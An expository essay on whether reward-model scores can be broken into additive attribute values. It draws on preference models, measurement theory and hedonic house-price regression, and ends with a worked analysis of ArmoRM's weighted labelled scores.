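# Can learned reward functions be broken into additive attribute values?

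## What it means for a reward to be additive

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a single score. Developers train these networks on preferences from people or other AI systems, then use the scores to train the language models behind chatbots and other assistants. Many attributes of a response can affect its score, such as whether it is correct, whether it is harmful and how long it is. One can ask how much each attribute adds to the score. Correctness might add two points, for example, and a worked explanation one more. Hedonic regression, a method from economics, divides the price of a house in this way among its floor area, bedrooms and location.

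An auditor with such a list of values would know a good deal about what the training encourages, but the list makes sense only if the score is a sum of those values. Suppose that showing the working raises the score of a correct answer but doesn't change the score of a wrong one. Then showing the working has no single value, and any one number for it is an average that depends on the mix of right and wrong answers the analyst collected.

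### From comparisons to scores, and from scores to a policy

People find it hard to put a number on a paragraph of text but can reliably say which of two paragraphs is better, as Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. The training data for a reward model therefore consist of a prompt, a response that an evaluator preferred and a response that the evaluator rejected. To turn such pairs into scores, developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has a long history in ranking sports teams. Under this model the log odds of preferring response A to response B equal the difference of their rewards:

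P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the chance of preferring A is 73%, and if it is 3 higher, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the Bradley-Terry model assumes every response has one fixed utility, each evaluator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. If that distribution is Gaussian instead, the result is an older model due to Thurstone. Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula, so a single score has no probabilistic meaning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes the same point when it warns against reading scores as probabilities.

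In the next stage, developers train a language model, called the policy, to write responses that score well. A penalty keeps it close to the model it started from. In the ideal solution Rawat gives, the policy's probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r/λ), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the response's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty.

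This procedure gives each response a single score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this as a limitation, because the reward model has to trade safety against helpfulness within that score, and suggests scoring the two separately as one remedy. A reward that makes this tradeoff is not necessarily additive, because the rate at which it weighs safety against helpfulness can change from one response to the next.

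### The double-difference test

Take one prompt and two attributes that a response can have or lack, say showing the working and being correct. There are four kinds of response, and the reward is additive in the two attributes if

r(both) − r(first only) − r(second only) + r(neither) = 0.

Rearranged, the equation requires r(both) − r(second only) to equal r(first only) − r(neither), which means the first attribute adds the same amount whether or not the second is present. Economists call that amount the attribute's implicit price. Any nonzero value on the right of the equation is an interaction. In a regression, this value is the coefficient on the product of two yes-or-no variables, and *The geometry of G × E*, a paper on how genes and environments combine, writes it out from the four cell averages in the same way.

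The following numbers give a double difference of 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2.

| Response | Reward | Logarithm of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 |
| Shows working only | 2 | 0.69 |
| Correct only | 3 | 1.10 |
| Both | 6 | 1.79 |

A reward is not additive if showing the working adds 1 point to a wrong answer and 3 points to a correct one. The gap between those two effects, here 2 points, is called the double difference, and in an additive reward it must be zero. With more than two attributes, it must be zero for every pair, whatever values the other attributes take. For attributes that come in amounts, such as length, it must be zero between any two levels. An additive reward can still be nonlinear, because the hundredth word may add less than the tenth. Linearity also requires each attribute to have a fixed weight per unit.

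### Three claims that sound alike

People who call a reward additive may mean that it is a sum over attributes named in advance, such as correctness and length. This is a claim about how the score changes when responses change, and the double difference can refute it. It is also the claim an auditor needs, and "additive" without qualification is best reserved for it.

They may instead mean that the score is a sum over internal parts of the network. This is true of the usual reward model because its last step multiplies each coordinate of a hidden vector by a fixed weight and adds up the products. But this doesn't show that the score is additive in correctness and working, because a single coordinate can respond to both and could produce the whole interaction in the table.

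Or they may mean that an additive formula predicts the score well, which it can do even when there is a large interaction. If the four kinds of response in the table are equally common, the best additive formula predicts 0.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 5.5, which accounts for 13/14 of the variance. An analyst who relied on that fit would report that showing the working is worth 2 points, which is wrong for every response in the table.

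*The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (Perline, Wright and Wainer, 1979) gives a similar example with real data. The Rasch model, a relative of Bradley–Terry from educational testing, makes the log odds of passing an item the sum of a person's ability and the item's easiness. The paper applied it to 490 people released on parole, scored on nine yes-or-no items such as employment and drug history. The overall misfit was 0.91, where chance alone would give about 1, and only one item appeared to fit poorly. But splitting the sample by total score showed that the easiness of six of the nine items changed from group to group. The overall statistic didn't reveal this because it averages over people and items, while the second analysis tested for the specific pattern that additivity rules out.

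The features must be "named in advance" because an analyst who can choose them freely can make any reward additive by using the reward itself as a feature, with a weight of 1. Less blatantly, the analyst could add a third feature to the table, "correct and shows working", and write the reward as 1 point for every response, plus 1 for showing working, 2 for correctness and 2 for the combination. The sum is then exact, but the third feature is just the interaction between the first two. Showing working still adds 1 point to an incorrect response and 3 points to a correct one.

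### The same responses on another scale

The last column of the table gives the logarithms of the rewards. Their double difference is zero because 6 is 2 times 3. The four responses and their order are the same on both scales, but the attributes interact in the original rewards and add in the logarithms.

Any non-linear rescaling of an additive quantity creates interactions, given enough data to detect them, as *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* observes of genetic studies. *Discourse on measurement* works through an example from psychology, in which two experimental conditions have additive effects on the strength of a memory but still interact in the share of words recalled. The same can happen when rewards are converted to win rates. Suppose two attributes add 2 points each to the reward, with no interaction, and every response is compared with a fixed opponent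 whose reward equals that of the response with neither attribute. The win rates are 50% with neither attribute, 88% with either one alone, and 98% with both. Their double difference is −28 percentage points, entirely because a win rate cannot exceed 100%.

The choice of scale matters when a policy is trained under the penalty described above, because the exponential in Rawat's solution depends on the size of the rewards. Suppose the starting model produces the four kinds of response equally often and λ is 1. Training on rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 yields a policy that writes the fully good response 93% of the time, while training on their logarithms yields one that does so 50% of the time. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to rank responses correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would work as well. This is right for picking the best response out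 of a batch, but not for training a policy under this penalty.

### What a ranking can settle

Conjoint measurement is the branch of measurement theory that studies how much an ordering alone can reveal about additivity. Gérard Debreu in 1960 and R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey in 1964 found conditions under which an ordering of combinations guarantees that some additive scale exists. Perline and colleagues put the question in practical terms by asking whether a monotonic rescaling can remove the interaction.

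When two yes-or-no attributes each move the score in the same direction whether or not the other is present, a suitable rescaling removes the interaction, as the logarithm did above. If either attribute's direction flips, no rescaling can remove it. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* makes the same distinction between interactions whose plotted lines cross and those whose lines do not. In a reward, suppose a safety warning raises the score of a response with risky instructions but lowers the score of a harmless one. No rescaling can give the warning a single value, because the sign of its effect depends on the rest of the response.

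Larger tables must meet more conditions to be additive. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, describe two main conditions. Independence means that the levels of one attribute keep the same order whatever the level of the other. The Thomsen condition concerns three levels of each attribute, say a, b and c for accuracy and p, q and r for length. If (a, r) ties with (c, q), and (c, p) ties with (b, r), then (a, p) must tie with (b, q). On an additive scale, the two ties mean that a + r = c + q and c + p = b + r. Adding these equations and cancelling c and r gives a + p = b + q, so an ordering that violates the condition has no additive scale.

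To guarantee such a scale, Narens and Luce also need the ordering to be complete and transitive, every change in one attribute to have a matching change in the other, and no difference to be infinitely large compared with another. When three or more attributes matter and the ordering is continuous, Debreu's theorem requires every subset of attributes to be independent of the rest, instead of the Thomsen condition. The original theorems also allow a multiplicative form, which makes no difference here because logarithms turn products into sums. Perline and colleagues test double cancellation, a version of the Thomsen condition with inequalities, by counting violations in every three-by-three piece of a table, but a table can pass all of these checks and still not be additive.

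A ranking of the four responses in the example is therefore weak evidence, because it is equally consistent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 and with their logarithms.

### What choice frequencies add

If 95% of evaluators prefer one response to another, and only 60% do in a different comparison, the difference in value seems larger in the first pair. Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960, republished in 2013) uses the same mathematical result for choice frequencies and independent attributes. Baccelli and Mongin's *Choice-based cardinal utility* (2016) states that, under suitable axioms, someone chooses w over x at least as often as y over z exactly when u(w) − u(x) is at least u(y) − u(z). A utility with this property contains more information than a ranking. The paper calls a utility relatively cardinal if, once the form of the representation is given, only its zero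 and unit can still be chosen freely.

This comparison distinguishes the two columns of the table. With rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, Bradley–Terry implies that evaluators prefer "both" to "correct only" 95% of the time and "shows working only" to "neither" 73% of the time. With the logarithms of those numbers as rewards, both figures are 67%. The comparison also works without the logistic formula. As long as the same increasing function converts every reward gap into a probability, the double difference is zero exactly when the two frequencies are equal.

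Bradley–Terry thus fixes the scale, apart from a constant for each prompt. Evaluators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt doesn't change the probability of any choice. Rawat illustrates this with a toy problem about replacing an engine, in which mileage corresponds to the prompt. The rewards recovered from preferences are 0.76 too low for both actions at low mileage and 0.10 too high for both at high mileage, but the difference between the actions is exact. The constant cancels from a double difference if all four responses answer the same prompt, but may not otherwise. For example, if "both" and "neither" answer one prompt and the other two responses answer another, the result is off by twice the difference between the two constants.

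The unit of reward is also a convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that attribute weights and the noise in people's choices enter the model only as a ratio, so doubling both leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Whether a double difference of 2 is large therefore depends on the noise, but a double difference of zero remains zero in any unit.

In practice, nobody observes most of these frequencies. Chatbot rankings can draw on 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, but a typical response in reward-model training appears in only one comparison, as Sun and colleagues note. The network has to estimate the rest from similar responses, and *ResponseRank* (2025) cautions that the network's scores are comparable only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons.

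A more serious problem arises when evaluators are more decisive about some pairs than others. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with three responses in which A narrowly beats both B and C, while B beats C by log odds five times as large. The evaluators' order is A, B, C. Yet when all the margins are small, the best Bradley–Terry fit puts B above A, because B's decisive win over C raises its estimated value. If decisiveness can vary freely from pair to pair, very different values fit the same choices, and an apparent interaction between attributes may only reflect differences in how closely people looked.

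### Three ways for the sum to fail

Attributes may interact, so that the value of one depends on the presence or amount of another. An unlisted attribute may affect the reward and tend to occur with a listed one, which then gets the credit or blame for its effect. Finally, the data may not identify the weights. For example, if two attributes always change together in the compared responses, many different sets of weights predict the same choices.

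## House prices: how hedonic regression works and where it fails

All three failures occur in the housing market. Economists have applied hedonic regression to house prices thousands of times since the 1970s, according to Bishop, Kuminoff and colleagues in *Best Practices in Using Hedonic Property Value Models for Welfare Measurement*. Many of these studies try to value things that aren't sold separately, such as clean air or a short commute, by comparing the prices of houses that have more of them with the prices of houses that have less.

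### The price function and the buyer's choice

The theory behind these studies comes from Sherwin Rosen's *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets* (1974), which describes a product as a list of measured amounts, z = (z₁, ..., zₙ). For a house, these might be its floor area, lot size and distance from a park. Each list has a market price, P(z). A buyer picks one house and spends the rest of their income on other things.

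Suppose the next square foot of floor area costs $150. A buyer who values it at $200 should choose a larger house, and one who values it at $100 should choose a smaller one. Buyers stop where the next square foot is worth what it costs, so at the chosen house the slope of P equals the buyer's marginal willingness to pay, which is the most the buyer would pay for a little more of the attribute. In symbols, ∂P/∂zᵢ = Uᵢ/Uₓ, where Uᵢ is the extra utility from a little more of attribute i and Uₓ is the extra utility from another dollar of other spending.

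Likewise, builders add more of an attribute until the slope of P equals the cost of adding a little more. The price function therefore touches a different buyer's bids and a different seller's offers at each house. Its slope shows what a buyer would pay for a small change to the house they bought, but not what they would pay for a much larger house. Rosen notes two exceptions. P traces out the buyers' common bids if all buyers are identical, and the sellers' common offers if all sellers are identical.

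This theory doesn't require P to be a sum. A shop can't charge much more for a large bag of flour than for two small ones, because customers would buy the small bags. Buyers can't split or combine houses this way. Rosen's example is that two six-foot cars are no substitute for one twelve-foot car, since nobody can drive both at once. Without such arbitrage, the price of an attribute can rise or fall with its amount and can depend on the other attributes in the package.

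Rosen proposed estimating the model in two stages. In the first, the analyst regresses sale prices on attributes, using whatever formula fits best, and computes the slope of P at each house sold. In the second, the analyst treats these slopes as prices and relates them to the amounts people bought and to their incomes, ages and education. The second stage is meant to recover demand curves, which would show the value of large changes as well as small ones. Witte, Erekson and Sumka made an early attempt at both stages in *An Estimate of a Structural Hedonic Price Model of the Housing Market* (1979). They studied dwelling quality, dwelling size and lot size, and found the negative coefficient that theory predicts for each.

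### One garage, two prices

Suppose a garage adds $20,000 to the price of a suburban house and $60,000 to the price of a city house, where street parking is difficult. The double difference is $40,000, so the price is not additive in garage and location. A regression with one term for the garage and one for the location will still estimate a single price for garages.

If half the houses in each area have garages, the pooled price is an average weighted by the number of houses in each area. It is $30,000 when a quarter of the sample is in the city and $50,000 when three quarters is, though no buyer faces either price. The share of houses with garages also matters, because the regression gives more weight to an area, for a given number of houses, when that share is closer to half. With equal numbers of city and suburban houses, but garages at half the suburban houses and only a tenth of the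 city ones, the pooled price is about $30,600. Two analysts could therefore publish different garage prices for the same metropolitan area without either making an arithmetic mistake.

Adding a third term, for houses that are in the city and have a garage, solves the problem in this example. This is harder in general, because eleven attributes form 55 pairs and the analyst may not know which attributes interact.

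An additive formula sometimes fits the logarithm of the price when it doesn't fit the price itself. If a garage adds $20,000 to a $200,000 house in the suburbs and $60,000 to a similar $600,000 house in the city, it adds 10% in both places, and the logarithm of the price is exactly the sum of a location term and a garage term. Economists often use such a "semi-log" formula. But buyers pay in dollars, and the garage still costs them three times as much in the city.

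### Attributes missing from the list

The sum can also hold exactly and still give the wrong prices. Suppose that

price = 100 × size + 50 × quality,

and that quality rises by 0.6 on average for each extra unit of size. An analyst with no data on quality regresses price on size alone and gets 100 + 50 × 0.6 = 130. The general formula is

estimated price of size = b₁ + b₂ × d,

where b₁ is the true price of size, b₂ is the price of the omitted attribute, and d is the amount by which the omitted attribute rises with each unit of size. The error, b₂ × d, disappears only if the omitted attribute is worthless or unrelated to size. If larger houses were of lower quality, with d at −0.6, the same regression would give 70.

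Houses that are one unit larger do sell for 130 more on average. But an owner who adds 20 units of size without improving the quality should expect a gain of 2,000, while the regression predicts 2,600. A larger sample doesn't correct this error. Checking the fit doesn't help either, because if quality followed size exactly, the regression on size alone would predict every price perfectly and still overstate the owner's gain.

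Bajari, Cooley and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory-Based Approach to Hedonic Price Regressions with Time-Varying Unobserved Product Attributes*, name curb appeal, landscaping and crime as attributes that buyers can see but a typical data set lacks. Omitting curb appeal would be harmless only if it were the same, on average, for small houses in poor neighborhoods as for million-dollar houses in exclusive ones. Desirable attributes tend to occur together, so a regression that omits some of them usually overstates the prices of those it includes. An auditor who regresses a reward model's scores on length alone may likewise conclude that the model rewards padding, when the longer answers in the sample scored higher because they were more often correct.

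### How much the choice of formula matters

A flexible formula can capture interactions, but its extra terms can also absorb the effects of missing attributes. To find out which problem is worse, an analyst needs to know buyers' true willingness to pay, which can't be observed in real sales. In 1988 Maureen Cropper, Leland Deck and Kenneth McConnell therefore simulated a housing market, using data from Baltimore and samples of 200 houses, and compared six formulas. The linear formula adds up attributes to give the price, the semi-log formula adds them up to give the logarithm of price, and the log-log formula uses logarithms of both price and attributes. The Box-Cox linear formula uses a power transformation estimated from the data, chosen from a family that includes these three. The two quadratic formulas, one of them with Box-Cox transformations, add squares and products of attributes and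 so allow interactions.

The Box-Cox quadratic formula had the lowest average error when every attribute was included, but the simpler formulas did best when one was missing or replaced by a rough substitute. This result influenced the field for decades. *Which Hedonic Models Can We Trust to Recover the Marginal Willingness to Pay...* (Kuminoff, Parmeter and Pope, 2010) looked at 69 housing studies that cited the result and found that 80% relied mainly on the linear, semi-log or log-log formula.

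Kuminoff and colleagues ran a much larger simulation. They started from about 104,000 house sales in Wake County, North Carolina, between 1992 and 2000, with eleven attributes such as floor area, age and commuting time. They gave simulated households one of three utility functions and adjusted the spread of tastes until the simulated prices resembled the real ones. Households bid until each house went to its highest bidder and each household had exactly one house. The researchers then knew what every household would pay for a little more of each attribute and compared this with the estimates from 54,000 regressions covering 540 models.

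The following table gives the average error for one of the utility functions, as a percentage of true average willingness to pay, in samples of 2,000 houses. The omitted attributes are neighborhood income, the share of residents under 18 and the distance to the nearest shopping center. In the last column, the regression includes a separate constant for each census tract, a small area defined for the census, so it compares houses within the same tract.

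| Formula | Nothing omitted | Three attributes omitted | Three omitted, tract constants added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40 | 81 | 43 |
| Semi-log | 34 | 71 | 38 |
| Log-log | 37 | 78 | 40 |
| Box-Cox linear | 35 | 76 | 41 |
| Quadratic | 26 | 64 | 28 |
| Box-Cox quadratic | 13 | 71 | 26 |

The first column shows the error caused by the wrong formula alone. The linear formula missed by 40% even though the analyst had every attribute that mattered to the households. Omitting three attributes roughly doubled the linear formula's error and made the Box-Cox quadratic formula's error five times as large. Tract constants removed most of the added error, and the flexible formulas were then clearly the most accurate.

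The table contradicts the earlier advice to use simple formulas when attributes are missing. Sample size explains at least part of the difference, because formulas with squares and products need a lot of data. When Kuminoff and colleagues analyzed all their regressions together, increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 houses cut the error for neighborhood attributes by 17 percentage points with the quadratic formula and by 11 with the Box-Cox quadratic. But with a different utility function and randomly chosen omissions, the simpler Box-Cox linear formula had an error of 23%, compared with 31% for the Box-Cox quadratic.

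These percentages are for the average household, and the errors for individual households were far larger. Even with no variables omitted, the standard deviation of these errors was more than one and a half times the average willingness to pay under every formula. It was highest for the Box-Cox quadratic, which had the most accurate averages.

### Boundaries, policy changes and repeat sales

Unlike an auditor, who can lengthen a response and run the reward model on it again, a housing economist can't enlarge a house and repeat the sale. Economists therefore look for situations that come close to such an experiment.

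One way to isolate the value of an attribute is to compare houses on either side of a boundary. Two houses separated by a school district line may share the same shops, streets and air but send children to different schools, so the gap in their prices can help estimate the value of the school. Sandra Black used this kind of comparison in 1999. Another way is to use a change in policy. Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone (2005) estimated the value of cleaner air from differences in whether places met federal air-quality standards. A third is to compare two sales of the same house, which removes the effect of anything about the house and its surroundings that stayed constant, even if the analyst has no data on it.

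Each remedy has limits, as Bajari, Cooley and colleagues point out. Many attributes have no convenient boundary or policy change. Where one exists, it may shift the attribute too little for a precise estimate, or only over a narrow range. Using it may also require a strong assumption. Chay and Greenstone, for example, have to treat the whole United States as a single housing market. Repeat sales don't remove the effects of changes between sales, such as a noisy neighbor moving in or a street losing its large trees.

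Bajari and colleagues try to recover the missing information from earlier prices. If a house sold in 1998 for 10% more than its listed attributes predict, its buyers presumably saw something that isn't in the data. Suppose that 80% of such a premium usually lasts until 2003. If the house sells again that year, the analyst expects an 8% premium and attributes any difference from it to new developments. The method assumes that buyers make no systematic mistakes in predicting those developments. Applied to sales in the San Francisco Bay Area from 1990 to 2006, it implies that a 1% increase in ground-level ozone lowers house prices by 0.60%, compared with 0.16% for sulfur dioxide and 0.07% for particulate matter. Ignoring changes in the unlisted attributes would considerably understate the benefit of cleaner air.

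Another difficulty is that a large policy change can alter the implicit prices. Suppose each minute of commuting lowers a house's price by $1,000. A new highway then cuts the commute from one suburb from 30 minutes to 20, while a house closer in keeps its 10-minute commute. Short commutes are now less scarce, so each minute lowers prices by $600. The commuting penalty falls from $30,000 to $12,000 for the suburban house and from $10,000 to $6,000 for the closer house. The suburban house therefore gains $14,000 relative to the closer one, or $1,400 for each minute saved, which is more than the implicit price of a minute either before or after the highway.

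Kuminoff and colleagues tested for this by simulating the effects of a real highway in Wake County. They estimated the value of a shorter commute with the linear, semi-log and log-log formulas. Pooling sales from before and after the highway, as if implicit prices had stayed the same, produced errors of 76% to 87% even when no attribute was missing. Letting every implicit price differ between the two periods reduced the errors to between 16% and 39%.

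When the researchers also left out neighborhood attributes, two of which changed over the period, this better method had errors of 33% to 43%. A regression with tract constants that used only sales from before the highway had errors of 17% to 23%. Before-and-after data therefore do not always improve the estimates, even in a simulation that assumes a clean natural experiment and no moving costs.

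### Why the slopes don't reveal demand

Rosen's second stage requires a curved price function as well as accurate slopes, as Rosen recognized. If the function is a straight line, with each unit of land costing 100, every buyer faces the same price per unit however much land they buy. Some choose large lots and others small ones, but the data don't show what any of them would do at a different price.

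But with a curved price function, buyers choose the marginal price along with the quantity. Suppose a lot of size z costs 50z + z², so the next unit of land costs 50 + 2z. Two buyers have marginal values of 120 − 3z and 170 − 3z. They buy lots of 14 and 24 units, where their marginal prices are 78 and 98. An analyst who draws a line through these two points gets a slope of +2, which is the slope of the marginal price schedule, and wrongly concludes that people pay more for additional land the more they already have. Each buyer's demand curve slopes down at −3.

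Two buyers with marginal values of 92 − z and 122 − z would have bought the same two lots at the same prices. The choice of demand curve matters when the change is large. For the buyer with 14 units, ten more are worth 630 if the curve's slope is −3 and 730 if it is −1, while multiplying the current marginal price by ten gives 780. Reward weights are similarly limited as a guide to what people want. Even if a weight correctly measures how much evaluators value a little more detail in typical answers, it may greatly overstate the value of the much longer answers that a policy learns to write.

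Brown and Harvey Rosen (1982), in *On the Estimation of Structural Hedonic Price Models*, warned that Sherwin Rosen's procedure could lead to major identification problems of this kind. Brown (1983), in *Structural Estimation in Implicit Markets*, sets out the algebra. If the first stage gives a marginal price of g₀ + g₁z, and the second stage regresses that price on z and income, the second stage fits perfectly, with an intercept of g₀, a coefficient of g₁ on z and a coefficient of zero on income. The regression only recovers the first-stage formula because the analyst used that formula to compute the price from z.

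Instrumental variables, the standard remedy when price and quantity influence each other, don't help here because they give the same coefficients. The method uses a factor that shifts one side of the market, such as building costs, to estimate the other side.

A perfect fit would alert most researchers, but milder versions of the problem are harder to notice. Brown suspects one in a 1978 study by David Harrison and Daniel Rubinfeld of the demand for clean air. They calculated each area's willingness to pay from its pollution level and median house value, then regressed the result on pollution and income. House values and income had a correlation of 0.82, so income may have acted as a proxy for the house values used in the calculation. The apparent demand curve would then largely reproduce their formula for willingness to pay. An auditor who regresses a reward model's scores on the inputs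 to its own formula will likewise recover that formula, which may not match what the evaluators wanted.

Dennis Epple and Timothy Bartik raised a further objection in 1987. Even if the formula doesn't just reproduce itself, unobserved taste affects both the lot size a buyer chooses and its marginal price, because a buyer with an unusual love of gardens will choose a larger lot and therefore a different marginal price. Building costs fail as an instrument in a hedonic market, although they would normally be a good one because they affect what sellers offer but not what buyers like. The builders who can supply large lots cheaply end up selling to the people who love gardens, so sellers' costs are related to buyers' tastes.

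Data from a second city can help distinguish two buyers who made identical choices in the first. Suppose the next unit of land in the second city costs 20 + 2z. The buyer whose marginal value is 120 − 3z chooses 20 units there, at a marginal price of 60, while the buyer whose marginal value is 92 − z chooses 24 units, at a marginal price of 68. This works only if similar people in the two cities have the same tastes. Brown argues that a single market can be enough in principle, but that the same number of observations is generally more useful when it comes from several markets.

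Ekeland, Heckman and Nesheim gave a more fundamental reply in *Identification and Estimation of Hedonic Models* (2003), published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2004. They argue that the problem described by Brown and Rosen comes mostly from approximating a curved model with straight lines. The problem arises when the marginal price is a straight-line function of the attribute, as in Jan Tinbergen's 1956 model, which requires quadratic preferences and technology and exactly normal distributions of people and firms. When they drew just 10% of each distribution from a second normal distribution, the marginal price became curved. They prove that for a broad class of models with one attribute, straight-line marginal prices are a rare exception.

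The curvature helps because it lets the analyst use the buyer's own traits as instruments. Suppose a buyer's marginal value for land depends linearly on lot size and income, and unobserved tastes are unrelated to income. The chosen lot size then rises linearly with income if marginal prices follow a straight line, but nonlinearly if they curve. In the curved case, income squared can serve as an instrument because it helps predict the lot a person buys but doesn't appear in their demand equation.

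This reply shows that identification from a single market is possible, but it is harder in practice. In the example, the estimate will be wrong if income squared affects how much people value land, and imprecise if the marginal price curve is nearly straight. The general proof also requires unobserved tastes to be unrelated to observed traits, and it covers only one attribute. Houses have many, and some are always missing from the data.

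### Predicting prices from text and photographs

Some uses of hedonic regression need only accurate price predictions. A price index, for example, must compare this year's products with last year's, many of which are no longer sold, and a model can estimate what each product would cost in both years.

*Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI* (Bajari, Cen and colleagues, 2021) describes such a model for clothing sold by Amazon. One network converts a product's title and description into numbers, and another does the same for its photograph. Further layers compress the results into 256 numbers, which the paper calls a value embedding. The predicted price is a weighted sum of these numbers, with new weights each month. On products not used in training, the model accounts for 80% to 90% of the variation in price.

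The paper's preferred index shows clothing prices falling by 0.98% a year between 2013 and 2017. An index restricted to products for sale in both of the months it compares shows a fall of 3.12% a year. Official consumer price statistics show a fall of 0.31% a year.

The final step of this model is exactly additive, but it adds up 256 weighted, learned numbers rather than attributes named in advance. None of these numbers stands for sleeve length or silk, so the weights aren't a list of attribute prices. The weights also aren't unique. Suppose a price is 3a + b, where a and b are two of the learned numbers. If c = a + b and d = a − b, the same price is 2c + d. Both versions predict every price equally well, so the prices can't determine whether the weights should be 3 and 1 or 2 and 1.

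The paper does show that the slope of the predicted price equals customers' average marginal willingness to pay if the attributes the analyst observes are independent of those only the customer sees. But that result applies to an attribute the analyst can measure and vary. To put a price on longer sleeves, an analyst would still have to define sleeve length, change it while keeping the rest of the garment the same, and check whether the effect differs between a shirt and a coat.

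## ArmoRM: a reward built from nineteen labelled scores

The clothing-price model adds up 256 unnamed numbers. Developers of a reward model can avoid this problem by training each term of the sum on ratings of a named attribute. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built such a model, ArmoRM, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They wanted users to be able to see, for example, that 40% of a score came from helpfulness and 60% from length, and then to remove the part that came from length.

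ArmoRM is now an older model, and researchers have since tried other ways to make rewards interpretable. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* describes a model that predicts named concepts and computes the reward from them, and a method for choosing which concept labels to collect. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, distill a trained reward model into written rubrics. ArmoRM is still a good test case for an additive reading because its reward is a weighted sum of labelled scores.

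### Nineteen scores from one hidden state

ArmoRM starts from an earlier reward model, which a team including Wang and Xiong had trained on preference pairs, using Meta's Llama 3 language model with 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues froze this network, so nothing inside it changed afterwards. For each prompt x and response y, the network produces a hidden state f(x, y), which is a list of 4,096 numbers. Each score is a weighted sum of those numbers:

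rᵢ = wᵢ · f(x, y)

Linear regression sets the weights wᵢ so that the scores come as close as possible to the ratings in the training data. There are only about 78,000 weights, so an ordinary processor can fit them.

A preference dataset records only which of two responses was better, so a pair rated 1 and 5 on a five-point scale looks the same as a pair rated 2 and 3. Wang and colleagues therefore used the original ratings from eight datasets, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. No response had ratings for all nineteen attributes, so the regression skipped the missing ones.

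Five of the scores come from the HelpSteer dataset: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Five come from UltraFeedback: instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and an overall score. Another five concern computer code, one concerns safety, and the other three are general scores from other datasets. Helpfulness appears twice because 200 human annotators rated HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback, each with different instructions. A user who asks how much ArmoRM rewards helpfulness must therefore specify whether they mean the human annotators' score or GPT-4's.

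One of the nineteen scores, UltraFeedback's overall score, is a general verdict rather than an attribute. Giving it any weight is a mild version of using the reward as its own feature, because the list was supposed to break that verdict down.

Freezing the network also limits what the scores can measure, because each score can only be a weighted sum of the values in the existing hidden state. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open-weight reward models and found that they inherit differences in values from the language models they are built on. Fitting labelled scores on the last layer doesn't remove such a bias from the layers below.

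### The verbosity correction

Wang and colleagues found that most of the scores correlated strongly with verbosity. The weights in the next step can't be negative, so they couldn't cancel this out. The researchers instead subtracted a multiple of the HelpSteer verbosity score, v, from each score:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢv

They chose each λᵢ so that the corrected score had zero rank correlation with v across the UltraFeedback data.

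Suppose λ is 0.3 for helpfulness. A response with a helpfulness score of 0.80 and a verbosity score of 0.90 drops to 0.53, while one with scores of 0.70 and 0.40 drops to 0.58, so the shorter response now scores higher. This is the right result if the longer response was padded. If it was longer because it covered more of the question, the correction wrongly lowers its score, because λ mixes the effects of length and completeness, much as a regression on house size alone mixes the effects of size and quality.

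The correction also gives verbosity a negative weight in the reward. If the weights on two other scores are 0.6 and 0.4, and their λs are 0.3 and 0.1, each extra unit of verbosity lowers the reward by 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22. A user who looks only at the weights on the corrected scores won't see this penalty.

Zero correlation in one dataset also doesn't guarantee that the final reward is neutral about length. Suppose a corrected score rises with verbosity on coding prompts and falls by the same amount on casual ones, so the two effects cancel in the pooled data. If ArmoRM weights this score at 0.8 on coding prompts and 0.2 on casual ones, the reward favors long code answers four times as strongly as it penalizes long casual ones.

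### Weights that depend on the prompt

The last part of ArmoRM is a small network called the gate. It reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the response begins, and produces nineteen weights that are at least zero and add up to one. The reward is the sum of the corrected scores multiplied by these weights:

R = g₁(x)r₁′ + ... + g₁₉(x)r₁₉′

Wang and colleagues reasoned that safety should count heavily for prompts that could easily lead to a dangerous answer and little for math problems. They trained the gate on ten preference datasets with the Bradley–Terry model, leaving everything else frozen.

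The ratings run from 0 to 1, so most rewards are less than 1 apart, and even a gap of 1 implies only a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. Training therefore multiplies the gaps by a learned number that starts at 100. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for examining reward models, reports average gaps of 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. When multiplied by 100, even a gap of 0.02 implies an 88% chance.

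This example uses two scores, helpfulness and safety, both assumed to be already corrected for verbosity. The gate weights them 0.9 and 0.1 on an algebra prompt, and 0.3 and 0.7 on a prompt about household chemicals.

| Helpfulness | Safety | Reward, algebra | Reward, chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

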